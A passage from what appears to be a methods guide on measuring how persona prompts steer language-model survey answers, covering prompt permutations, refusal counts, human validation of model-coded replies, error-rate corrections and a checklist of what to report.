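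The researcher can also replace the ten repetitions of each prompt with varied prompts. Crossing the four arrangements with five instruction wordings and two kinds of label gives 40 versions of each question, and asking each version once still takes 8,000 calls. The steered and unsteered runs should use the same 40 versions.

Three additions address artifacts that permutations do not remove. Agreement should express one side of the issue in half the statements and the other side in the rest, so that acquiescence cancels out. Every prompt should let the model decline to answer, and the researcher should count how often it declines in each condition. A third condition, which adds 4,000 calls, would use an irrelevant persona, such as someone who enjoys gardening, to show how much the answers change just because the prompt includes a persona.

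The free-text subset could have 400 replies, two per question with the persona and two without. Spreading them over all 100 questions gives a standard error of 5.4 points for the average change, compared with 6.7 points for ten replies per condition on only 20 questions. A subset of this size can confirm only large effects.

A model can code all 400 replies. Two people should then each code the same 200 of them, half from each condition, without knowing which replies came from the steered model. At a minute per reply, this takes under seven hours of work in total. Their codes give the coding model's error rates in each condition. If the rates are similar across conditions, the earlier formula corrects the measured change, which means dividing it by 0.8 when both error rates are 10 percent. If the rates differ between conditions, the researcher has to correct each condition's share before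 subtracting. Each error rate would be based on about 50 replies, so a rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 4 points.

The precision figures follow from arithmetic, but choosing the arrangements, wordings and control persona takes judgement. Researchers should make these choices, and choose the main score, before looking at any results.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a steering score or repeat the measurement:

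- The exact prompts, including the persona, the instructions, any example answer and any words that start the model's reply, together with the model's version and the date.
- Every order and labeling of the options, how many answers came from each, and how the researcher mapped them back.
- The read-out. For token probabilities, this includes the total probability on valid labels before rescaling. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, reports that the answer digits carried 99.7 percent on average. For free text, it includes the coding instructions and the agreement with human coders.
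- The decoding settings, the number of samples and the level of reasoning effort. The same paper also sends an identical prompt a second time to measure how reliably a model repeats its answers.
- Non-answers in the steered and unsteered conditions separately, divided into refusals, unreadable replies and neutral choices, with the scoring rule for each.
- The steering gain in every format tested, alongside the average, and which format the researcher had chosen as the main one in advance.
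- The scores of content-blind baselines on the same questions and with the same averaging: random guessing, always picking the first line, always picking the same label, always agreeing, and an even spread over the options. These need no model calls.
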